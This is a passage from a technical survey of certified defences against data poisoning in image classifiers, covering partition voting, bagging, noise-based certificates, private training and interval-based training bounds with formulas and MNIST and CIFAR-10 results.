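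Finite Aggregation trains d times as many networks as DPA. On one graphics processor, Rezaei and colleagues needed about 3 hours to train the 250 networks of DPA on CIFAR-10 and 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16. Its advantage over DPA disappears at large budgets. At r = 500 on MNIST, Finite Aggregation with d = 32 has a certified accuracy of 31.09%, slightly below DPA's 32.42%. This is probably because a prediction can be certified against 500 poisoned points only if nearly all networks vote for the same digit, and the networks that share a bucket then seldom disagree.

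As d grows, the subsets become more and more like independent random samples of the training set, which other defences draw directly.

### Run-Off Election

Rezaei and colleagues use two rounds of voting. The first is an ordinary vote that selects the two leading classes. In the second, every network votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. Each network calculates a score for every class, so if the leaders are 3 and 1, a network that first voted for 5 can still help decide between them. In a simple majority vote, its vote would not affect the margin between the two.

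In the earlier example with 50 networks, class 3 led class 1 by 30 votes to 12, and classes 5 and 8 received four votes each. Suppose six of the eight networks that voted for 5 or 8 score 3 above 1. Class 3 then wins the second round by 36 to 14. The attacker needs to change 11 votes to force a tie that class 1 wins, compared with nine under the simple majority.

The certificate is harder to calculate because the attacker has more ways to win:

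- The runner-up can overtake the winner in the second round.
- Two other classes can overtake the winner in the first round, so that it never reaches the second.
- A third class can overtake the runner-up in the first round and then beat the winner in the second.

Rezaei and colleagues bound the number of poisoned points needed for each route and take the smallest. When the networks train on DPA's partitions, class b can overtake class a only with at least half the gap between them in poisoned points, rounded up, where

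gap(a, b) = V_a − V_b + 1[b > a]

The third route requires the attacker to win both contests. The same poisoned point may help in both, so the bound is the larger of the two numbers, not their sum.

Removing the winner in the first round means closing two gaps at once. A poisoned point can turn a vote for the winner into a vote for one of the two challengers, which closes that challenger's gap by two and the other's by one. If the gaps are i and j, the smallest number of points follows from the recursion

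E(i, j) = 1 + min(E(i − 1, j − 2), E(i − 2, j − 1))

which stops when either gap is 1 or less, where E is half the larger gap, rounded up. In the example, the easiest pair of challengers is class 1 with a gap of 18 and class 5 or 8 with a gap of 27. The gaps add up to 45 and each point removes at most three, so the attacker needs at least 15 points. If class 3 would also beat every other class head to head by at least 36 to 14, the cheapest attack is the one that takes 11 points. The certified radius is then 10, compared with 8 under the simple majority.

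### What the second round gains and where it loses

The second round needs no extra training, and the defender can add it to DPA or to Finite Aggregation. Rezaei and colleagues also tested it on "boosted DPA", an idea from an anonymous reviewer. Here the defender trains d networks on each partition with different seeds and averages their scores, so that each partition still has one vote but a steadier one. These are their certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 with k = 50, where r counts insertions and deletions:

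| Method | Networks trained | r = 5 | r = 10 | r = 15 | r = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 58.07% | 46.44% | 33.46% | 19.36% |
| DPA with run-off | 50 | 59.80% | 49.09% | 36.04% | 21.30% |
| Finite Aggregation, d = 32 | 1,600 | 61.31% | 50.31% | 36.03% | 19.93% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off, d = 32 | 1,600 | 62.56% | 52.55% | 38.83% | 21.97% |
| Boosted DPA, d = 16 | 800 | 61.00% | 50.94% | 39.29% | 25.97% |
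| Boosted DPA with run-off, d = 16 | 800 | 61.87% | 52.71% | 41.51% | 27.47% |
| Boosted DPA with run-off, d = 32 | 1,600 | 65.99% | 61.51% | 56.13% | 47.61% |

And on MNIST with k = 1,200:

| Method | Networks trained | r = 100 | r = 300 | r = 400 | r = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 1,200 | 92.11% | 77.12% | 61.78% | 32.42% |
| DPA with run-off | 1,200 | 92.38% | 79.43% | 65.42% | 37.15% |
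| Finite Aggregation, d = 32 | 38,400 | 92.97% | 80.17% | 64.34% | 31.09% |
| Boosted DPA, d = 16 | 19,200 | 92.55% | 80.23% | 67.25% | 41.32% |
| Boosted DPA with run-off, d = 16 | 19,200 | 92.70% | 81.75% | 69.67% | 44.81% |

Adding the run-off to DPA raises certified accuracy by up to 4.73 points on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the largest gain is 4.17 points, at r = 40 with k = 250, although the paper's text gives 3.14. These gains are much larger than the variation between training runs. When Rezaei and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 training 16 times with k = 50, the standard deviation of certified accuracy was about 0.2 points.

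DPA with run-off uses fewer networks than the methods compared here, but its certified accuracy is not always higher. With 50 networks, it is 1.5 points behind Finite Aggregation with 1,600 networks at r = 5 and 1.2 points behind at r = 10. The two are level at r = 15, and DPA with run-off is ahead at r = 20. It is behind boosted DPA with 800 networks and no run-off at every budget in the table, by 4.7 points at r = 20. It is also behind boosted DPA at every budget tested on MNIST. With k = 250 on CIFAR-10, however, DPA with run-off beats boosted DPA by 0.6 to 1.5 points with a sixteenth of the networks.

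The run-off slightly lowers clean accuracy, probably because networks that are poor at recognizing a particular image now also help decide its label.

The last row of the CIFAR-10 table, for d = 32, calls for caution. It gives the largest improvement that Rezaei and colleagues report over Finite Aggregation, 27.68 points at r = 20, but doubling d from 16 to 32 should not matter that much. With k = 250, doubling d from 8 to 16 changed none of the reported figures for boosted DPA with run-off by more than 0.3 points, and on a traffic-sign dataset, going from 16 to 32 changed them by at most about 0.4. Until someone reproduces this improvement, the row for d = 16 is the safer guide to what the method can do.

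### The best current figures

These still seem to be the best results against attackers who can insert and delete images. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) describes partition-based voting as the state of the art against general poisoning and cites the same three methods. On MNIST, plain DPA with 3,000 partitions still has the largest median radius reported for these methods (509 with different seeds and 513 with a single shared seed), though boosted DPA with run-off has the higher certified accuracy when k is 1,200. On CIFAR-10, boosted DPA with run-off has a median radius between 10 and 14 with d = 16, and 18 or 19 if the figures for d = 32 are right.

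Voting rules may have limited room for improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of poisoned points any defence can tolerate is roughly the size of the training set divided by the number of examples needed to learn the task. If so, DPA and Finite Aggregation are within a constant factor of the optimum, provided that their base classifiers learn from as few examples as possible. That factor could still be large in practice, and the conjecture is unproved in general.

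### Looking inside the base classifiers

Certificates for label flips have more obvious room for improvement. SS-DPA assumes that a single flipped label can change a base classifier's vote to any class, which is plausible for a classifier trained on 20 labels but much too pessimistic for one trained on 5,000. EnsembleCert, a method by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, instead calculates the fewest flips needed to make each base classifier vote for each class. It then finds the combination of changed votes that overturns the majority with the fewest total flips.

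In the example with 30 votes against 12, the attacker must change nine votes. If each change takes five flips, the smallest successful attack takes 45, so the certificate is 44 flips instead of 8.

Finding the fewest label flips that change a single network's prediction is the hard part. Mohgaonkar and colleagues do it for infinitely wide networks, which are equivalent to simpler models that compare the test image with every training image. In the simplest case, each training image adds a fixed weight to the score of its own label, based on its similarity to the test image. With two classes, the best attack is to flip the most influential labels one by one until the prediction changes. The result is exact for the infinitely wide network but approximate for a real one, with an error that shrinks as the network gets wider.

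With strongly regularised base classifiers, whose predictions a few labels cannot change, the median certified radius on CIFAR-10 was 219 label flips with 10 partitions and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the medians were 356 with 12 partitions and 82 with 1,200. With weak regularisation, by contrast, more partitions gave larger radii, as in Levine and Feizi's experiments.

These medians do not exceed SS-DPA's 392 and 645. Mohgaonkar and colleagues take the median over correctly classified images only, whereas Levine and Feizi require half of the whole test set to be certified. Counting only correctly classified images can raise the median but never lower it, so the gap would be at least as wide if both used the same definition. The base classifiers also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the certificate.

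The new method does better at larger budgets. A single infinitely wide network, trained on all of CIFAR-10 with no partitions, still has some certified accuracy at up to 1,000 label flips, while SS-DPA with 1,000 partitions cannot certify anything beyond 500. On MNIST 1/7, a single model kept a certified accuracy of close to 80% at a budget where the best ensemble of the same models had fallen to zero. Splitting the data can therefore lose robustness to label flips that the base classifier already had.

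This does not yet extend to attackers who change the images. EnsembleCert could in principle combine certificates for altered images in the same way, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues say that finding efficient certificates of that kind for the base classifiers is an open problem.

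## Voting among classifiers trained on random samples or noisy data

With disjoint partitions, each poisoned point can reach only one classifier. The bagging defence of Jia and colleagues instead draws each base classifier's m training examples at random with replacement. If m is small, most of these samples contain no poison, and the classifiers trained on them vote as they would have without the attack. Other researchers had proposed bagging as an empirical defence in 2011, and Jia and colleagues proved how much poison it withstands.

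### How often a sample contains poison

Suppose an attacker modifies r images. Each draw misses all of them with probability 1 − r/n, so a sample of m draws contains at least one with probability

hit = 1 − (1 − r/n)^m

For 100 modified MNIST images and samples of 30, this is 4.9%. For 100 modified CIFAR-10 images and samples of 500, it is 63%.

Now imagine training a classifier on every possible sample and letting them all vote on a test image. Let p_A be the winning label's share of this ideal vote, p_B the runner-up's share, and L = p_A − p_B the lead. In the worst case, every classifier whose sample contains poison switches from the winner to the runner-up. The winner then loses at most hit and the runner-up gains at most hit, so the prediction is safe as long as L is greater than 2 · hit. Solving for r gives the certified radius against modifications:

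r* = ⌈n(1 − (1 − L/2)^(1/m)) − 1⌉

where ⌈…⌉ means rounding up. For the other kinds of attack, the formulas are

deletions: r* = ⌈n(1 − (1 − L)^(1/m)) − 1⌉
insertions: r* = ⌈n((1 + L)^(1/m) − 1) − 1⌉

An attacker who only deletes images can take votes from the winner but cannot create new samples that favour the runner-up. An attacker who only inserts images can create new samples, but all the old ones can still be drawn, and their votes don't change. Both therefore have to delete or insert more images than an attacker would have to modify. When Jia and colleagues allowed any mixture of deletion, insertion and modification, certified accuracy was the same as for modification alone.

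With a lead of 0.8 and Jia and colleagues' default sample sizes, the radii are:

| Attack | MNIST (n = 60,000, m = 30) | CIFAR-10 (n = 50,000, m = 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Modifications | 1,013 | 51 |
| Insertions | 1,187 | 58 |
| Deletions | 3,134 | 160 |

The 20-fold difference comes almost entirely from the sample size. For a given lead, the radius is roughly proportional to n/m, which is 2,000 for MNIST and 100 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 samples are larger, presumably because a network can learn very little about animals and vehicles from 30 pictures.

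Bagging, which trains classifiers on random samples, can tolerate more modifications than the disjoint partitions of Levine and Feizi. If each classifier sees 50 MNIST images, the largest possible radius is 826 modifications for bagging and 300 for 1,200 partitions. This is partly because a modified image can move from one partition to another, changing up to two votes, while in bagging it replaces the original in the same samples. Random samples also sometimes contain several poisoned points, and the extra ones don't help the attacker.

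The defender also doesn't need to make training repeatable by fixing seeds or sorting the data, because the shares p_A and p_B already average over the random draw of the sample and any randomness in training.

Jia and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be certified without assumptions about the base classifiers. For any larger attack, they can construct a learning algorithm that produces the same vote shares on clean data, but for which the attack changes the winning label or forces a tie. Real networks are probably less fragile, since one poisoned image among thirty will rarely give an attacker full control of the result.

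### Estimating the vote from 1,000 classifiers

There are 60,000³⁰ possible samples of 30 MNIST images, so nobody can compute the ideal vote. Jia and colleagues estimate it the way a pollster estimates an election, by training N = 1,000 classifiers on random samples. For each test image, they

1. count the votes for each label;
2. compute a lower bound on the winner's true share and an upper bound on the runner-up's;
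3. abstain if the lower bound is not above the upper bound;
4. otherwise put the two bounds into the calculation in place of p_A and p_B, and search for the largest safe r.

The bounds in the second step are Clopper–Pearson bounds, which are exact for counts of this kind. If 900 of the 1,000 classifiers vote for a 3, the lower bound is the true share at which the probability of 900 or more such votes equals a chosen small value.

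Jia and colleagues use the same 1,000 classifiers for all 10,000 test images, and with that many images some of the bounds might fail by chance. They therefore use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error probability among all the bounds. They allow a total of 0.001, which over 10,000 images and ten labels gives each bound a failure probability of one in 100 million. All 10,000 radii are then simultaneously correct with 99.9% confidence.

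Using confidence bounds instead of the observed vote shares reduces the radii. If an MNIST image gets 900 votes for one label and 100 for another, the observed lead is 0.8. The bounds are about 0.84 and 0.16, so the proven lead is only 0.68 and the radius drops from 1,013 to about 820. With 10,000 classifiers and the same shares, the radius would be about 955. With the original 1,000 classifiers, raising the total error probability from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the radius only to about 835. Jia and colleagues also found that certified accuracy rises with the number of classifiers, N, and is fairly insensitive to the error probability.

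Even if all 1,000 classifiers agree, the size of the vote sample limits the proven lead to 0.96, so no image can have a radius above 1,300 modifications on MNIST or 65 on CIFAR-10 at the default sample sizes. When only two labels receive votes, the winner needs about 590 of the 1,000 to avoid an abstention.

The proof applies to the ideal vote, which the 1,000 classifiers only estimate. Poisoning the training data changes the ideal vote and may reduce the right label's lead to almost nothing. The right label still wins, but 1,000 classifiers are too few to confirm such a small lead, so the algorithm will probably abstain. A certificate of 1,013 modifications therefore does not guarantee that the deployed system will return the right label after that many modifications.

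Jia and colleagues certified an accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST at r = 100 using samples of 100 images. An attack with r = 100 reaches 15% of the samples, so certifying an image requires a proven lead of at least 31 percentage points in the vote. Base classifiers that use pretrained features do much better on CIFAR-10. On MNIST 1/7, the method far outperforms earlier ones.

### Random labels

To defend against label flips, Rosenfeld and colleagues consider a vote among classifiers, each trained on a different noisy copy of the training set. The defender makes each copy by flipping each label independently with probability q.

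With two classes, suppose the clean and poisoned training sets differ in r labels. The random flips make the two hard to tell apart. A standard measure of how distinguishable they remain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here equals

KL = r(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q)

It is zero at q = 1/2, where the labels are pure noise, and grows as q approaches zero. If the winning label has a share p of the vote, the prediction is certain to survive r flips as long as

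r ≤ −ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q))

In bagging, a poisoned point has no effect on most of the classifiers. Here a flipped label is in the training data of every classifier and only the noise conceals it, so the vote has to be extremely one-sided. At q = 0.12, certifying 100 flips requires that fewer than one classifier in 10¹³² vote for the other label. Polling classifiers cannot establish a proportion that small. By this formula, a million classifiers in complete agreement would certify only three flips.

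Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid polling by using a linear classifier, which they fit by least squares to a fixed set of image features. With labels of 0 and 1, its score for a test image is a weighted sum of the training labels,

score = a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + … + aₙyₙ

and it predicts 1 if the score is at least 1/2. The weights a₁, …, aₙ depend on the images but not on the labels, so the defender computes them once for each test image. Random flips turn the score into a sum of independent random terms. The Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far such a sum can stray, then gives

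P(score ≤ 1/2) ≤ min over t > 0 of e^(t/2) · E[e^(−t·a₁y₁)] · … · E[e^(−t·aₙyₙ)]

where E is the average over the random flips. The defender finds the best t numerically, converts the result into a lower bound on p, and puts that into the formula for r. No noisy copy has to be made and no ensemble trained, and the radius holds with certainty instead of 99.9% confidence. The probabilities are so small that Rosenfeld and colleagues needed a high-precision arithmetic library. They also describe a slower, exact calculation that certifies about twice as many flips for the same bound on p.

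The features must not depend on the labels under attack, so they come from elsewhere:

| Dataset | Source of the features | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1/7 | network trained on the other eight digits | at least 75% at 520 flips |
| Dogfish | network trained on ImageNet without its dogs and fish | 81.3% at 23 flips |
| MNIST | 30 components computed without labels | 50% at fewer than 215 flips |
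| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR, trained without labels | 50% at 175 flips |

The MNIST figure is inferred from Levine and Feizi's median of 645 flips, which is more than three times as high. On MNIST 1/7, clean accuracy is 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network. On Dogfish, certified accuracy stays above 50% until the attacker flips more than 5% of the 1,800 labels.

More noise makes each flip harder to detect but also brings the vote closer to a tie. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that harder tasks needed less noise. On Dogfish they used q = 0.0001, at which about 84% of the noisy copies would contain no flipped labels. The guarantee then depends entirely on events too rare to observe in any experiment, and it can be computed only because a linear classifier allows exact arithmetic. Neural networks have no comparable formula, so the method is limited to networks whose earlier layers the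 defender can train without the labels under attack.

### Noise on the images

To protect against faint changes to the pixels, Weber and colleagues add Gaussian noise to every pixel of every training image and train one network on each noisy copy of the dataset. Their guarantee covers any attack whose whole-set ℓ2 distance is less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. As the vote becomes more one-sided, Φ⁻¹(p_A) increases, but slowly. If all 1,000 networks agree, R is about 1.2 on MNIST, where σ is 0.5, and about 0.5 on CIFAR-10, where σ is 0.2. Spread over 100 MNIST images, a distance of 1.2 lets the attacker brighten one pixel in each by about an eighth of the full range.

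Networks trained on noisy pictures do badly on clean ones. Weber and colleagues therefore add noise to the test image too, using a different pattern for each network. They generate the pattern from a hash of the network's file, so the same network always uses the same pattern and the proof still holds. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, adding noise to the test images raised certified accuracy from about 20% to about 80%.

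The experimenters tested backdoors with a trigger of size 0.1, such as one pixel in the middle of the image brightened by a tenth of the range. Certified accuracy was 23% to 24% on MNIST and 24% to 25% on CIFAR-10. These figures count only triggered test images that fooled an undefended network, so they are not comparable with certified accuracy on an ordinary test set. The experimenters also used pretrained networks, which they fine-tuned on only 0.1% of each training set, or about 60 MNIST images and 50 CIFAR-10 images. Clean accuracy was 92.6% on MNIST and about 57% on CIFAR-10, no more than about three or four points below that of undefended networks.

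Weber and colleagues can compute the ideal vote exactly for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image by looking up the most similar training images. But these classifiers had a certified accuracy below 2% on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Noise on a small sample

Bagging counts a classifier as lost if its sample contains even one poisoned point, however slightly that point was altered. Adding noise to the full training set accounts for how slight an alteration is, but every network is then trained on all the poisoned points. Zhang and colleagues combine the two methods in BagFlip. They draw a random sample and, with a fixed probability, change each pixel in it to another value. They can randomise labels in the same way, and against backdoors they also add noise to the test image.

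To compute a radius, they compare how likely each possible outcome (a noisy sample together with a noisy test image) is with clean data and with poisoned data. Their own small example has four outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability with clean data | Probability with poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | 40% |

Suppose the winning label has 95% of the vote with clean data. In the worst case for the defender, these votes come from the outcomes that the attack makes rarer. Outcome 1 comes first, then outcomes 2 and 3, which brings the total to 90%, and half of outcome 4 supplies the last 5%. With poisoned data, the same outcomes have a probability of 10% + 40% + 10% + 20% = 80%. The winner therefore keeps at least 80% of the vote, and with two classes the prediction is safe. This reasoning applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about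 the best way to decide between two statistical hypotheses. Jia and colleagues and Weber and colleagues also use the lemma in their proofs.

Real noisy samples have far too many outcomes to list. Zhang and colleagues group them by the number of poisoned examples in the sample and by the number of pixels that differ from the clean data minus the number that differ from the poisoned data. All outcomes in a group have the same ratio between their probability under the clean data and their probability under the poisoned data. With samples of 100 black-and-white digits, this leaves at most about 16 million groups. Some of the probabilities are too small for ordinary floating-point numbers, so the program stores them as exact fractions.

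BagFlip assumes a limit on the number of pixels the attacker changes in each image. If every pixel may change a little, it can certify no more than bagging. Its calculation also treats the label as one more pixel, so pixels and labels must have the same number of possible values. BagFlip therefore cannot certify against an attack on both the images and the labels of all ten digits if the pixels are only black or white.

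### The mixture bound

Each of these proofs applies to one combination of sampling, noise and attack budget, so a new combination requires a new derivation. Rose and Oprea replace the derivations with a general method for their four-part budget.

Let P be the distribution of the noisy sample and test image with clean data, and P′ the distribution with poisoned data. For any number β ≥ 0, let H(β) be the largest value that P′(A) − β · P(A) takes over all events A. Up to a constant, this is the hockey-stick divergence. It follows that

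P′(A) ≤ β · P(A) + H(β)

for every event A. If A is the event that a classifier votes for the runner-up, this limits how far the runner-up can rise. If A is the event that it votes for anything but the winner, it limits how far the winner can fall. The winner stays ahead if some pair β₁, β₂ satisfies

β₁(1 − p_A) + H(β₁) + β₂ · p_B + H(β₂) < 1

When β₁ = β₂ = 1, the condition is that the lead exceeds 2 · H(1). For plain bagging, H(1) is the probability that a sample contains poison, so the condition is the same as the rule of Jia and colleagues.

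The difficulty is to compute H when there are nᵐ possible samples. Rose and Oprea pair each clean sample with the poisoned sample that draws the same positions in the training set. Both members of a pair are equally likely, and the divergence between two mixtures with matching weights is at most the weighted average of the divergences between the pairs. With Gaussian noise, the worst case for a pair depends only on s, the number of poisoned examples in the sample. The nᵐ terms therefore collapse into m + 1:

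H(β) ≤ Σ P(s) · H_s(β), for s = 0, 1, …, m

P(s) is the probability that exactly s of the m draws are poisoned, which follows a binomial distribution. For β = 1, and an attacker who may move each image by at most d_train,

H_s(1) = 2Φ(d_train · √s / 2σ) − 1

To see what this gains, take 300 poisoned MNIST images, or 0.5% of the training set, with the sample size of 100 and the noise level of σ = 0.5 that Rose and Oprea use for MNIST. For β = 1, the leads that the vote must have are:

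| Limit on the change to each image (d_train) | Lead required |
|---|---|
| none (plain bagging) | 79 points |
| 2 | 76 points |
| 1 | 57 points |
| 0.5 | 33 points |

Trying other values of β can lower these figures. The table shows why a per-image limit of 2 hardly helped in Rose and Oprea's experiments. With σ = 0.5, an image that has moved by 2 can be distinguished from the original about 95% of the time, so the noise hides almost none of the change. A defender could add more noise, but the networks would recognise fewer digits and the leads would shrink. When the attacker may make large changes, Rose and Oprea recommend bagging alone, without pixel noise.

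Their method gives exactly the same radii as Jia and colleagues' method for modifications, and the same radii as BagFlip. They point out that BagFlip's proof assumes the classifier has access to which training examples the sample contains. A real network receives only the noisy pictures, so its predictions may be more robust than either certificate guarantees.

### Results on four datasets

Rose and Oprea tested the method on MNIST, MNIST 1/7, CIFAR-10 and a two-class subset of CIFAR-10 with 10,000 training images of airplanes and birds. They trained 10,000 networks for each of the two MNIST tasks and 1,000 for each of the two CIFAR-10 tasks. Plain bagging always had the highest accuracy when there was no attack, as expected, since noise makes the images harder to learn from.

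Gaussian noise was usually the best choice. Uniform noise was competitive only when the budget limited the sum of the absolute pixel changes and the attacker had poisoned less than 1.2% of the images. Under the same kind of budget, Laplace noise, which produces more extreme values, was slightly better than Gaussian noise once the poisoned share reached 1.5%.

Sampling made the largest difference against backdoors. On MNIST 1/7, with each training image and the test image allowed to move by 1, the method of Weber and colleagues had no useful certified accuracy beyond 0.5% poison. Rose and Oprea certified over 45% of the test images at 2% poison, or 260 poisoned images. A sample of 100 training images contains only two of those 260 on average, so the noise has to mask a distance of about √2, roughly one eleventh of √260. However, 45% is still below the roughly 50% that a constant classifier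 achieves.

Rose and Oprea kept each label with a probability of 90% and otherwise replaced it with a wrong one. When the attacker could also change the labels of the altered images, this label noise improved on plain bagging for the two-class datasets but not for MNIST or CIFAR-10. On MNIST 1/7, with samples of 30, some predictions had certified radii of up to 3.5% of the training set, or about 455 images. Plain bagging cannot certify more than 297 modifications at that sample size, even when the vote is unanimous.

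Rose and Oprea's explanation is that an image still contains plenty of information after noise has altered many of its pixels, whereas each image has only one label, which a single change makes wrong. A sample of 30 contains about 15 examples of each digit on MNIST 1/7 but only three of each on full MNIST, and in both cases about three of the 30 labels will be wrong. Those errors do little harm on MNIST 1/7, but on full MNIST they could ruin the training data for a whole class.

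The method requires training thousands of networks, and it provides no rule for balancing smaller samples against stronger noise. Rose and Oprea say they do not understand this tradeoff well. Their results depend on a few hand-picked settings for each dataset, so other combinations might certify more.

### Certificates from private training

Differential privacy was developed to protect the people whose data a model learns from. A differentially private training algorithm adds enough randomness that changing one training example cannot alter the probability of any outcome by more than a fixed factor, plus a small allowance. Ma, Zhu and Hsu pointed out in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) that this also limits how much a poisoned example can affect the model. Their guarantee is a lower bound on expected test accuracy after r changes to the training data, so it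 does not identify which predictions are safe.

The factor compounds with every poisoned point. Jia and colleagues used a factor of about 1.35 when they tested this approach. At that value, ten poisoned points give a combined factor of 20, which is enough, by the simplest form of the calculation, to let an accuracy of 95% fall to about 5%. Fifty poisoned points give a factor of about three million. A smaller factor requires more randomness in training, which lowers clean accuracy.

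Later work reduced some of these losses. According to Rose and Oprea, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to single predictions and improved the analysis of what a group of changes can do. Saxena and colleagues (2026) applied the hockey-stick divergence, which is closely related to differential privacy, to backdoors. One of their designs divides the training set into k disjoint parts as Levine and Feizi do, trains one network on each, and adds noise only to the test image. If the attacker reaches r of the parts, then

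H(1) ≤ r/k + (1 − r/k) · H_test(1)

where H_test(1) measures how well the noise hides the trigger. The attacker may control the r affected networks completely, while the others see nothing worse than a noisy trigger. Because the training images contain no noise, the defender trains the k networks once and can use them to certify any number of test images.

Private training does not always improve the other certificates. Weber and colleagues used differentially private networks as base classifiers in their method and found no significant gain in certified accuracy.

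## Bounding every model that poisoned training could produce

Voting defences replace one classifier with hundreds or thousands. Another family of certificates keeps a single classifier and analyses its training instead. Each training set that the attacker could produce leads to some final list of parameters θ. Suppose the defender can compute a set Θ that contains all of these lists. The prediction for a test image x is then safe if every model in Θ agrees on it:

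f_θ(x) = f_D(x) for every θ in Θ

Θ usually also contains parameters that no attack could produce. A successful proof is still valid, but these extra parameters can make the proof fail for a prediction that is actually safe, so the aim is to keep Θ small.

### One step of Abstract Gradient Training

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training algorithm takes a batch of images and computes, for each image, how fast the loss rises as a parameter θ increases. This rate is the gradient. The algorithm then moves θ a little in the opposite direction:

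new θ = θ − α · (average gradient over the batch)

where α is the learning rate. Abstract Gradient Training, which first appeared in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), does the same calculation with an interval [θ_L, θ_U] for each parameter instead of a single value.

An attacker who can insert any image at all can make its gradient as large as they like, and one such image could move θ anywhere. The defender therefore clips the gradients during training: any value above a limit κ becomes κ, and any value below −κ becomes −κ. With r arbitrary replacements in a batch of b images, one step is as follows:

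1. For each clean image, find the lowest and highest gradient it can have when every parameter may lie anywhere in its interval.
2. For the highest possible average, add up the b − r largest of the high values, add rκ for the poisoned points, and divide by b. Call the result G_U.
3. For the lowest possible average, add up the b − r smallest of the low values, subtract rκ, and divide by b. Call the result G_L.
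4. Replace θ_L by θ_L − α · G_U and θ_U by θ_U − α · G_L, and go on to the next batch.

The resulting certificate applies only to training that uses the same clipping. If the attacker can change images or labels only within fixed limits, clipping is unnecessary. In that case, the algorithm sums the high values for all b images and adds the r largest increases that the permitted changes could cause.

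For a neural network, the first step takes most of the work. The algorithm passes intervals through the layers. For example, multiplying a weight between 1 and 2 by an input between 0 and 3 gives a product between 0 and 6. The algorithm then works backward from the loss to compute intervals for the gradients in the same way. In the 2024 experiments, the whole procedure typically took less than twice as long as ordinary training. However, the calculation depends on the attack budget r, so each budget requires a separate run, whereas a voting ensemble trained once gives the certified accuracy at every r.

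### A worked example with one parameter

In the invented stroke-length data, the boundary between 1s and 7s depended on the average stroke length of each digit. Suppose a program learns the average for the 1s by gradient descent. Its only parameter is its estimate θ, and the loss for an image with stroke length x is (θ − x)²/2, so the gradient is θ − x. The batch contains four images with strokes of 1, 2, 2 and 3 pixels. θ starts at 4, the learning rate is 0.5, κ is 3, and the attacker may replace one image.

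The four gradients are 3, 2, 2 and 1. Without poison, their average is 2 and θ moves from 4 to 3. Under attack, the highest possible average is (3 + 2 + 2 + 3)/4 = 2.5 and the lowest is (1 + 2 + 2 − 3)/4 = 0.5. The new interval for θ therefore runs from 4 − 0.5 · 2.5 = 2.75 to 4 − 0.5 · 0.5 = 3.75.

If the average for the 7s is fixed at 8, the boundary lies halfway between θ and 8, somewhere between 5.375 and 5.875. Every model in the interval labels a 5-pixel stroke as a 1, so this prediction is certified.

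Two more steps on the same batch give:

| Step | θ without poison | Computed interval | Range that attacks can actually reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.75 to 3.75 | 2.75 to 3.75 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.59 to 3.97 | 2.00 to 3.59 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.36 to 4.62 | 1.63 to 3.50 |

After the second step, the computed interval includes boundaries as low as 4.8, so the 5-pixel stroke loses its certificate, even though no actual attack can push the boundary below 5 by then.

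### Why the intervals widen

The first computed interval is exact. The later ones are too wide because the update subtracts one interval from another as if the two were unrelated. To find the new lower end, it combines the lowest θ with gradients that only the highest θ would produce. In real training, a θ that is too high gets a larger downward update, which partly undoes the attack, but interval subtraction leaves out this correction. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) point out in *FullCert* that the new width is always the old width plus α times the width of the average gradient, so the interval can never shrink.

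The bounds are looser still when the model has more than one parameter, because the algorithm picks the worst r images separately for each weight, and the images that shift one weight the most are rarely the ones that shift another the most. The algorithm also allows r poisoned points in every batch, but the certificate covers only r points in the whole dataset, because the attacker might have put all of them into one batch.

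Sosnin and colleagues therefore often need larger batches, which dilute the poison, or fewer passes through the data than usual. The bounds also loosen as networks get wider or deeper, and they are weaker with many classes than with two.

### Results on images

In their MNIST experiment, Sosnin and colleagues use all ten digits and allow only label flips. Because the images are trusted, they first reduce each one from 784 pixels to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, a standard compression method that ignores the labels. They certify each test image separately. For small numbers of flips, their certified accuracy can exceed that of Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear classifier, but it is below that of partition voting at every number of flips tested. However, their interval calculation takes a few seconds, while the voting ensemble in this comparison has 3,000 networks and takes about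 20 hours to train.

A second experiment, closer to how a developer might use the method, uses retinal scans from OCTMNIST, with the dataset's four classes reduced to normal and abnormal. The experimenters train a small convolutional network without the rarest disease, drusen, and then retrain only its last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which show drusen and may be poisoned. Retraining provably improves accuracy until about 600 labels per batch, or 20% of the drusen scans, are wrong, at which point certified accuracy falls to the network's accuracy before retraining. Backdoors are much harder to certify against. Even with no poison in the training data, certified accuracy falls below 50% when each pixel of the test image can change by 0.009.

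The poisoning experiments do not include CIFAR-10.

FullCert applies the same interval arithmetic to a different attacker, who may alter every pixel of every training image and of the test image, but only by 0.0001. On MNIST 1/7, Lorenz and colleagues report a pointwise certified accuracy of 60% for a three-layer network trained from scratch. The accuracy is higher if the network is first trained on 100 images that the attacker cannot alter. They used all the pixels and reported 9,831 training and 1,938 test images, although the standard split would leave 11,007 and 2,163 after they set aside 2,000 images for validation.

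This is a weak guarantee. A constant classifier achieves about 50% accuracy, and if pixels run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one grey level in an ordinary image file. Changing all 9,831 training images by that much gives a whole-set ℓ2 distance of at most 0.28, compared with about 1.2 that Weber and colleagues' noise method can certify on MNIST. However, FullCert's guarantee is certain, not probabilistic, and applies to one ordinary network.

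### Exact calculation

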